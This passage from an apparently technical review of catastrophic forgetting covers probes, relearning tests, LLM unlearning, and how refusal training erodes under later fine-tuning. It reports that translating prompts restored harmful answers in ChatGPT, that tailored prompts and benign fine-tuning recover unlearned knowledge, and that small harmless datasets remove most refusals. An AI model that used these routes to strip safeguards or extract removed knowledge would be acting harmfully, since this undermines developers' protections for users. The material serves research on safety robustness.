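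Chance alone would produce substantial overlap. The SFT circuit contained 46% of the model's heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the base circuit. For RL, the figure would be 51%. Repeating the search on the same unchanged model might also find somewhat different heads, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report testing this. Their RL run started from the SFT model, so its higher overlap can't simply mean that RL preserved the original circuit. If the measurements are right, RL restored part of what SFT had changed.

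The RL model also kept more of its older abilities despite a larger KL from the base model. This doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the older tasks instead of the new one. The circuits were for chemistry, which the models were learning, so the overlap is little evidence of whether the representations behind the older abilities survived.

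## Measurements of internal representations

Comparing circuits shows which components a model uses, but not how much of the old information it retains. A linear probe measures this more directly.

To measure forgetting with a probe, a researcher:

1. trains the network on the old task and fits a linear classifier to its activations, as a baseline
2. trains the network on the new task and then freezes its weights
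3. runs the old task's training examples through the frozen network and saves the activations
4. fits a new linear classifier to those activations, using the old labels
5. tests this classifier and the network's own readout on further examples of the old task.

The test takes little compute because, as *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes, the frozen network processes each training example only once. The fall in the network's own accuracy is the behavioural forgetting, and the fall in probe accuracy is an estimate of representational forgetting.

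A network's accuracy can be very different from that of a probe, a new classifier trained on the network's activations. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two activations. Cats produce (3, 1), dogs produce (1, 3), and the readout outputs "cat" when the first number is larger. If further training swaps the two activations but leaves the readout unchanged, the network's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A probe trained on the swapped activations still scores 100%, because it only has to learn that a larger second number now means "cat".

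### Early results from image classifiers

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu investigated where in a network forgetting happens. They trained image classifiers on five classes of photograph and then on five others, with a separate readout for each task. During the second task, activations changed little in the early layers and a lot in the late layers. Resetting the late layers to their weights from before the second task recovered much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of early layers recovered much less.

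After a ResNet's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, a linear classifier fitted to activations from the whole network reached 75.9%. The same kind of classifier reached 42.0% on an untrained network, where guessing would give 20%, so some of its accuracy came from the images and not from anything the network had learned. The classifier also relied more on early layers after forgetting than before, so it may have bypassed damage in the late ones.

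Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, repeated the two-task experiment with a probe at each depth. These are their results for a ResNet, with the similarity scores that Ramasesh and colleagues had measured:

| Block of layers | Probe before new task | Probe after | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
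| 1 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 6 (nearest the output) | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

After training on the new task, the network's accuracy on the old task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, a loss of roughly 21 points, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block fell by only 5.7 points. Activations in the fifth block looked very different after the new task, yet the probe on that block lost only about one point.

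Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations of the activations and changes in their overall scale, but not changes in the scale of individual features. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance, multiplying one feature by 10 would lower the layer's CKA with its original activations from 1 to 0.20. A linear probe could compensate by dividing its weight on that feature by 10, so a low score doesn't show that a network has lost information.

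The gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's own was larger after ten tasks. The network's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide kept more information about the first task, with a probe accuracy of 70.5%, but its own accuracy was still only 21.2%.

### How much replay the features need

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, measured how much replay is needed to protect the features (the activations just before the readout) and how much to protect the network's own answers. They trained image classifiers on ten tasks in turn and varied the share of old data they replayed, from none to all of it. They compared three settings:

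- **Task-incremental:** each task has its own readout, as in the earlier studies.
- **Class-incremental:** one readout has to choose among all the classes so far.
- **Domain-incremental:** every task uses the same labels, but for new kinds of image.

Replaying a small amount of the old data kept the old classes separable by a probe. Preserving the network's own accuracy took far more replay, and the gap between probe accuracy and network accuracy closed only when the researchers replayed nearly all the old data. This gap was much smaller in the task-incremental setting. Networks pretrained on a large image collection lost almost no probe accuracy, even with minimal replay.

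Features were less secure in the domain-incremental setting, where probe accuracy also fell a lot. The losses were large in a harder test too, in which the researchers reduced the features to only ten numbers per image and replayed 5% of the old data:

| Setting | Loss in network's accuracy | Loss in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
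| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

*Percentage points, over four tasks of 25 classes each.*

A small amount of replay is therefore not always enough to protect the features. Pretraining does not fully protect them either. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* reports that most ways of fine-tuning a whole pretrained model greatly reduce its ability to recognise concepts outside the new task. This is compatible with the finding of Lanzillotta and colleagues, because they measured how much the networks forgot of the tasks learned after pretraining, not of what they learned during pretraining.

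### Why the readout fails first

Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the gap using neural collapse. When a classifier trains for long enough, its activations for the training images in each class converge towards a single point, and the readout's weights line up with those points. With a small replay set, the activations for the stored images collapse especially tightly, while those for the other old images remain more spread out.

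For example, suppose the first activation is 1 for every old cat and −1 for every old dog, while the second varies between −3 and 3 for both. The stored images have all collapsed to a second activation of 0. A readout that adds the two activations and outputs "cat" when the sum is positive classifies every stored image correctly, but it misclassifies a cat at (1, −2) as a dog. Training on the stored images can't correct this, because their second activation is always 0. A probe fitted to all the old data would learn to ignore the second activation.

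The stored images' average activations also end up too far from the centre. To test how much each error matters, the researchers built classifiers directly from the average and spread of the activations in each class. Accuracy fell sharply when they ignored the true spread, and fell further when they also took the averages from the stored images. A classifier that estimated both the averages and the spread from stored images did worse than the network's own readout. The two errors are therefore large enough to explain the gap, but the readout may fail for other reasons.

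Without replay, the network's activations for old images soon resemble those for images it has never trained on. The remaining differences between old classes lie in directions that the current task doesn't use, and weight decay shrinks them by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. At the settings of the main ResNet runs (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), halving them would take about 69,000 steps, more than four times as long as the training on each task. Turning weight decay off may not help, because it also limits the growth of the activations for new classes, and that growth makes the old classes harder to separate.

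Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove that any amount of replay keeps old classes partly separable in the long run. The guarantee is weak when there is little replay, and it relies on a simplified model in which old features are a mixture of fully trained and never-trained ones. It also doesn't cover early training on a new task, when much of the forgetting probably starts.

### A thin change over an old ability

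In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a language model often leaves an old ability intact and adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. They trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could count the *a*s and add 1. Models with little earlier training in counting *b* did well only on strings with this pattern, which suggests that they had learned the shortcut.

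In most cases, a probe could still read the number of *a*s from the activations about as well as before fine-tuning. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*s and worsened its performance on the new task, as expected if those neurons were the wrapper.

This result depended on fine-tuning with a low learning rate, about a hundredth of the pretraining average. When the rate was a tenth of the pretraining average, probe accuracy fell in models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining. The result therefore doesn't show that all fine-tuning preserves old abilities.

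Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in children's story models fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. Probes could still detect twists from the activations, again more clearly at the lower learning rate. In one version, 30 steps of retraining raised the share of stories with a twist from 12% to 56%, compared with a rise from 12% to 31% in a control model that had never trained on twists. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so what the fine-tuned model retained only made relearning faster.

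### Old features with new uses

A fine-tuned model can also keep its old features but use them in different situations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to Python code. The researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models with 2 to 9 billion weights, then applied them to the chat versions of the same models.

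The dictionaries still described the chat models' activations well. The share of variation they missed rose by 7% to 8% in total. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised it by about 5%, and switching to the chat model raised it by only 2% to 3%.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens for which the base and chat models' activations differed most in direction. The old dictionary described each activation with 100 features, and the two models typically shared only about 18 to 67 of them, or 10% to 50% of the features active in either model. The dictionary still approximated the chat model's activations more closely than the base model's activations for the same tokens did, so the low overlap wasn't simply due to the dictionary failing on the chat model.

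Of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in one chat model, only 5 were also in the base model's top 64. Strengthening the chat model's set made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, while strengthening the base model's set had almost no such effect. So the chat model appears to decide when to refuse using features that already existed in the base model. However, those 64 features only partly reproduced the known direction for refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, so fine-tuning may also have added something new.

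These results show that old features survive, but some abilities that relied on them may still be lost. For example, a model could keep its features for French words but lose the connections that use them to produce French sentences.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use or never had to learn. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applied probes to image classifiers after unlearning and found that the probes could often still identify the class the network was supposed to forget. The paper compares these networks with one retrained without that class, because even a network that has never learned a class may have features that help identify it. Without this comparison, high probe accuracy doesn't show that unlearning failed.

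Another problem is that the new classifier trains on old data, so some of its accuracy could come from new learning. Using fewer examples limits this, and *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) varies how much data its probes receive. In one test, Davari and colleagues avoided fitting a classifier by averaging the activations of five examples per class and assigning each new image to the nearest average. After ten tasks, this gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary network's own readout. But they had trained the network for this test with a different loss, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

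*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) finds that a linear translation of the new activations restores most of the probe accuracy on an old task. This suggests that the information was mostly misaligned rather than lost. For some training methods, the recovered accuracy declined slightly over longer sequences of tasks, which may indicate partial erasure.

Activations can also remain similar when the way the network works has changed, because a small overall change can matter a great deal if it affects something the model relies on. Comparing sparse features as well as raw activations can help find such changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) makes both comparisons for a small language model. The same caution applies to the similarity between rules in the artificial-grammar experiments.

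Causal tests address these problems by changing part of the network and measuring the effect on its output. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* switched off the features that had shifted most in a model fine-tuned on mathematics, then retested the model's accuracy. The results linked a small set of features to its mathematical ability, but they do not show whether older skills survived.

The layer resets by Ramasesh and colleagues are better evidence about old knowledge. They involve no new training on old data, and restoring the late layers' old weights recovers accuracy, which shows that those layers can still use the changed early layers' output. But the reset replaces the late layers' new weights, so it can't show what those layers had retained.

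Jain and colleagues removed neurons from the fine-tuned network without restoring old weights or fitting a new classifier, so the recovered counting must rely on what the network still contains. They used the old task to choose which neurons to remove, which could make the recovery look somewhat better than it is. Still, removing a few neurons is unlikely to create the ability to count from nothing.

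## Attempts to recover lost abilities

Jain and colleagues removed neurons to recover an ability, and other recovery tests rely on the same reasoning. If a small change to the prompt, weights or activations restores an ability, the model probably still stored most of what it needed for that ability. This inference holds only if the change could not have retaught the model the ability, which is hard to rule out when the change is more training.

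### Relearning in small networks

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) retrained a network on some of what it had forgotten and tested it on the rest. They first taught it 100 associations between random strings of ten bits, so knowing one did not help it guess another. They then trained it on five new associations, which damaged the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old associations, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The effect also appeared when they retrained it on only ten.

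The remaining associations could not have been inferred from the retrained ones, so the network's weights must still have held information about them. Hinton and Plaut explain the effect with a single-layer network whose weights have picked up random noise. Half of the n input units are active in each pattern, and two patterns have about n/4 active units in common. Noise on the weights from these shared units causes errors in both patterns, so correcting one tends to correct the other.

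The gradient rule from the theory section gives the size of the effect. Training on association A improves association B in proportion to g_A · g_B, which is the product of the two errors times the number of shared active units. If the noise has variance σ², that product averages σ²(n/4)². Training on B directly gives σ²(n/2)², so the indirect benefit is a quarter of the direct one. After a small step of retraining on 50 associations,

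gain on an untrained association / gain on a retrained one = (50 × ¼) / (1 + 49 × ¼) ≈ 0.94.

With ten retrained associations the ratio is still 0.77. It falls as retraining continues, so the clearest evidence of storage comes at the start.

Hinton and Plaut temporarily restored old memories by giving each connection a second, "fast" weight that learned quickly and then decayed to zero. The fast weights cancelled the damage caused by learning new associations, and the new associations returned as the fast weights decayed.

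Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) asked in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* whether McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network had really lost its ones facts. They rebuilt the network and trained it on the ones facts and then on the twos facts, after which it got 12.5% of the ones right. Three more passes through the ones raised this to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

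To check whether this was only a general head start with sums, Hetherington and Seidenberg also retrained the network on a mixture of ones and threes, having never taught it the threes. For the first five passes it did about equally well on both, but over the first 25 it made significantly fewer errors on the ones. The two sets were equally hard for an untrained network, so the advantage came from the earlier training. The advantage was smaller than the jump from 12.5% to 86.3% suggests, because a network already trained on some arithmetic also learned new sums quickly.

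### Changing only the prompt

Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so any ability it recovers must already be in the model, unless the prompt itself supplies it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. If so, a fine-tuned model could keep an ability but apply a different one, and a new prompt might recover the original.

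They first tested this on synthetic regression problems. In a simplified example, a model reads pairs of numbers in which the second is the first times a fixed slope, and has to complete a new pair. In pretraining the slope could be anything, but in fine-tuning it was always 1 or 2. The model reads 2 → 2.8 and 5 → 7 and has to give the output for 10. The slope is 1.4, so the answer is 14, but the model may treat this as a noisy problem with slope 1 and answer 10.

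Kotha and colleagues tried to recover lost abilities with conjugate prompting, which changes a prompt so that it needs the same ability but looks less like the fine-tuning data. For example, a prompt might contain outputs that are each 1.4 times their input, and ask for the output when the input is 10. Multiplying the outputs in the prompt by 10 makes the slope 14, which is very different from the fine-tuning problems. If the model still has its general method, it will now answer 140, and dividing by 10 gives the right answer, 14. In their synthetic experiment, fine-tuning improved performance on its own tasks but worsened it on others, and conjugate prompting recovered some of what the model had lost.

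Fine-tuning data for language models is mostly in English, so Kotha and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages. This recovered some of the in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) that instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the reasoning ability that fine-tuning on code had weakened. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

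*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning should be tested with prompts, because retraining produces a new model instead of testing the old one. Its method emphasises words in the question that the model relied on before unlearning. This recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling answers from the model's output probabilities. Choosing those words requires access to the original model, so the result is stronger evidence that the model still stored the knowledge than that an ordinary user would come across it.

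### Restoring the old text format

Instruction tuning also changes the kind of text a model is adapted to. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training on ordinary text restores a model's knowledge. They trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, for ten passes over the Alpaca instructions. They saved copies at different points in this training and briefly trained each on about 40,000 passages of web text, which together contained as many tokens as one pass over the instructions. To avoid teaching the models anything new, they chose passages that a Llama model could already predict well.

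After restoration, the copies predicted ordinary web text about as well as the base model did. On two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, restored copies of the smaller model matched or beat the base model for about the first four passes of instruction tuning, then fell short. For the larger model, this change came after about two passes. Zhang and colleagues call the early stage pseudo forgetting and the late stage actual forgetting.

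The differences are small, since the smaller model's MMLU scores all lay between roughly 41% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues compared the restored copies with the original base model rather than with a base model trained on the same web text, so the extra training may explain some of the early gains. The late shortfall is weak evidence of erasure because every copy got the same short retraining, and longer retraining might have closed the gap.

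Even so, the order of events fits the artificial-grammar experiments, in which the output changed long before the representations did. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports a similar result for image generators, where a few images restored unlearned concepts after short-term forgetting but were much less effective after long-term forgetting.

### Repairing a frozen model

A developer who has fine-tuned a model for one job may want its general abilities back without giving up the new one. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small side network, which plays a role like Hinton and Plaut's fast weights. The side network reads the model's activations at several layers and adds a correction just before the readout:

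repaired activation = fine-tuned activation + λ(x) × correction.

The gate λ(x) depends on the prompt x and lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the new job, where the model should behave as it did before the repair.

Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Tang and colleagues trained another network, a generator, to produce the side networks' weights. They started with versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on nine kinds of task, and trained a side network for each version. The generator takes as input a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, which is the average change in the model's activations on 150 general prompts. They then used the generator on models fine-tuned on three new tasks, without training on those models or using their task data.

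These are averages over the three repaired models of each family, calculated from the published scores:

| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all 15 general benchmarks | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Qwen, MATH | 39.3 | 12.3 | 38.4 | 97% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 71.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 | 37% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 52.8 | 63.8 | No loss |
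| Llama, all 15 general benchmarks | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 51% |
| Llama, MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 48% |
| Llama, MMLU | 64.0 | 28.3 | 31.7 | 10% |

Tang and colleagues report that the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score and kept 99.5% of their performance on the new tasks. But before repair, the fine-tuned models scored about 82% of the base average. Across both families, the repair restored about 62% of the score lost in fine-tuning.

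Part of that 62% is probably new learning. Tang and colleagues trained the repairs on labelled examples for the same kinds of test, and in some cases the repaired models beat the base model. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, for example, fine-tuning had not lowered the average score, but the repair still added 11 points. Giving the base model a side network trained the same way would show how much a repair adds when there is nothing to recover.

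Qwen's recovery on MATH is better evidence that the lost ability was still stored in the model. One of the fine-tuned models scored 0%, and its repaired version scored 35.8%. The side network has fewer than 10 million weights, about 0.13% of the main model's, and uses the main model's activations. It seems unlikely to have supplied that much mathematical ability by itself, though it may have led the model to finish its answers in a form the scorer accepts.

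Llama's MMLU score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have knowledge that a correction just before the readout can't recover.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Unlearning is meant to leave no recoverable knowledge, so researchers have reason to search thoroughly for any that survives. A common test counts how many steps of retraining restore the unlearned material. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this test has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps would show that the information was gone. Some methods also make a model slower to fine-tune, which can look like removal. Linear probes can also miss surviving information. Deeb and Roger note that probes have failed on models treated with a method called RMU, although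 cleverly worded prompts could still extract the information.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has removed that fact, the final weights should have been just as likely if the true answer had been 1949. In symbols, with Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

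Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a version of Hinton and Plaut's test. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. One set pairs twentieth-century events with their years. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of another, so correct answers about the held-out events suggest that the model kept that knowledge through unlearning. The amount of retraining then matters much less, because even a long run doesn't teach the model the held-out years.

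Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. Retraining the original model too allows for whatever a model gains from practising the question format.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the recovery rate on facts from pretraining was at least 88% for each of three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. Retraining therefore restored most of the accuracy on facts that were not in the retraining data.

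The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. An unlearned model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36% (25/70). A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. One of the unlearning methods, training on incorrect answers, had also lowered accuracy less than the others, so some of the accuracy counted as recovered had never been lost.

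Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Their results suggest that such tests can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) finds a related difference in models that handle both images and text, which forget fine-tuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge. One reason is that returning to the weights from before the fine-tuning removes the fine-tuned facts without harming anything else, while no such earlier version exists for pretrained facts.

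*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain the tested facts can restore unlearned content. It attributes this mainly to similar sentence structure in the harmless text and the unlearned content. A developer could therefore accidentally undo some unlearning by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

Some unlearning methods leave less to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied the held-out test to models that had reached nearly the same accuracy on the unlearned facts. Models trained with its method, which targets minor components of the representations, recovered less on both datasets. Matching the starting accuracy matters because a model that has unlearned less starts higher and has less room to improve, so its gain can look small even when it retains more of the facts.

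### When does retraining count as recovery?

The held-out test works only if the facts are independent. If a model relearns that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, it can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother without having stored it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) builds a dataset of family relationships around such deductions, and finds that current methods fail to remove even one fact so that it can't be deduced from others while keeping the model useful. To keep the facts independent, Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from one of their question sets. A direct check is to take a model that never learned any of the facts and train it on the first group. If it improves on the second group, the facts aren't independent enough.

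Skills such as French grammar are harder to test in this way because they do not divide into independent facts. Anyone who practises half of the sentences in a textbook will get better at the other half. The best control is therefore a model that never learned the skill, as in the bilingual and plot-twist experiments, and it should get exactly the same retraining. The useful measure is the gap between the two models early in retraining, because almost any model will learn the skill with enough data.

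*UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators that had unlearned one class of image, using a control model trained from scratch without that class. After brief retraining on a few examples, every unlearned model of celebrity faces produced more of the forgotten class than the control, which suggests that the models had retained some of what they had been trained to forget. But with handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the control.

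The result for digits doesn't show that unlearning removed the class. A model that had completely lost a digit should relearn it about as fast as a model that had never seen it, so one that relearns it more slowly has changed in some other way. Unlearning may have moved its weights further from the solution or made it harder to train in general. Relearning speed can also depend on how a network's weights are parameterised, regardless of what the network has learned. Each model was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

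A single control can mislead too, because two models trained on the same data from different starting points will not relearn at exactly the same rate. *Erased, but Not Gone* retrains a population of models without the unwanted data and tests whether the unlearned model falls outside their normal range. In many cases its representations fell outside that range, and the paper links these differences to a risk of recovery. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) adds that models with the same outputs can contain different features, and that these differences begin to matter when training resumes.

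## How refusals and other trained behaviours hold up under later fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over the Alpaca instructions and then gave it 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 and gave 31.8% of them the most harmful rating. The original model's rate was 1.8% in a related test that used a different system prompt.

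Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. The rate of harmful responses fell to 21.8% with 250 examples and was 22.1% with 1,000. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the loss of refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the possible causes were catastrophic forgetting of the safety training or a conflict between being helpful and refusing.

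### Recent measurements

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used the same 330 requests to test newer models. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and made additional versions of each with extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then trained every version, including the originals, on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or only 25 updates at their batch size.

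| Model | Harmful answers before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU before / after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% / 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% / 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% / 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3% / 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% / 70.9% |
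| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% / 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of refusals. That is fair for Qwen, but the released Llama model lost about 31% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28% on MMLU, close to chance. These settings damaged Llama quite broadly, beyond its refusals.

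LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, preserved both MMLU scores and most refusals. Whether a hundred harmless examples remove refusals therefore depends on how a developer trains on them. LoRA's protection weakened with more data. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama model gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the requests and the released Qwen model to 9.1%.

The language of the data matters too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on one language at a time, using LoRA, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. These are some of the results for the smallest models when the requests were in English:

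| Model | Before | Trained on English | Trained on Portuguese | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

*Share of harmful requests with which the model complied.*

Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model got worse in general. Its falling compliance with harmful requests may therefore not mean that it became safer. With a gentler LoRA setting, Gemma's compliance rose less, but it still reached between 36.8% and 44.8%.

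Testing only in English can miss weakened refusals in other languages. After training on other languages, Gemma-3 4B usually complied with fewer harmful requests in English. But after training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Changes in compliance were also not consistently related to changes in general ability, so a stable benchmark score is weak evidence that a model's refusals have held up.

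### Where refusals might fail

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a particular harmful answer is

P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token).

Safety training can make this product almost zero by lowering the first factor alone. In an extreme case, the model would never begin the harmful answer but would always complete it if something else supplied the first token.

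Safety training is likely to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers, for two reasons. People who write example answers rarely write one that begins to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in what to do after one. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that, on harmful answers, the KL divergence between safety-trained Llama and Gemma models and their base models was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

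Guo and colleagues suggest that the model still represents a request as harmful, but that fine-tuning disturbs the late layers that turn this information into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. This explanation is compatible with shallow alignment, which concerns positions in the answer rather than layers of the network.

A simpler explanation is that refusing is a learned behaviour like any other, and updates for a new task happen to damage it. If so, the gradient-interference rule from the theory section would apply to refusals as it does to arithmetic.

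These explanations make different predictions about recovery. If fine-tuning has changed only the first few tokens, restoring the usual opening should restore the refusal. If it has disturbed the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, a few safety examples should repair the link, and the recognition should be measurable even before the repair. If gradient interference is the cause, refusals should survive training on data whose gradients don't conflict with refusing. This explanation alone gives little indication of how quickly lost refusals would return, because interfering updates could damage either the link or the representations it depends on.

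### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the importance of the opening by limiting how far fine-tuning could change it. Their method multiplies the ordinary gradient for the token at position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t × [log π_aligned − log π]),

where π_aligned and π are the probabilities that the original and current models give that token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight w_t starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. A larger β_t makes it fall faster. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its gradient keeps only 2% of its normal weight at β_t = 2, but 89% at β_t = 0.1.

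The constraint preserved refusals on ordinary fine-tuning data. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| New task | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, constrained SFT | Task score, ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 / 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 / 37.4 |

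The original model's rate of harmful answers was 1.5%. The constrained model learned two of the tasks almost as well as the ordinarily fine-tuned one, so a failure to learn doesn't explain why it kept its refusals. This is good evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals in Llama-2 mainly by changing how answers begin. A Gemma model barely needed the constraint, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks never raised its rate of harmful answers above 2.9%.

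If a shallow change is the problem, deeper safety training should help too. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on artificial examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The model lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also reached later tokens, raising the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. This result measures only the depth of the suppression, which may not survive further training.

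### Does gradient conflict explain the loss?

Guo and colleagues tested interference by fine-tuning the three Llama versions on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least gradient conflict, using two different rankings. One ranking measured how closely each example's gradient resembled the gradient from a set of harmful answers. After training on its lowest-ranked examples, the models gave harmful answers to 53% to 55% of the requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With the other ranking, the rate was 62% to 71%, and for the version with the most safety training, the low-conflict examples led to more harmful answers than random ones.

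So conflict measured this way affects how many refusals the model loses, but avoiding the worst conflicts doesn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict is not the primary cause. The experiment is weaker evidence against interference in general, because choosing examples before training only takes into account their gradients at the starting weights. In the two-weight model from the theory section, the tasks had no first-order conflict at the start, and training on the second task still did a lot of damage.

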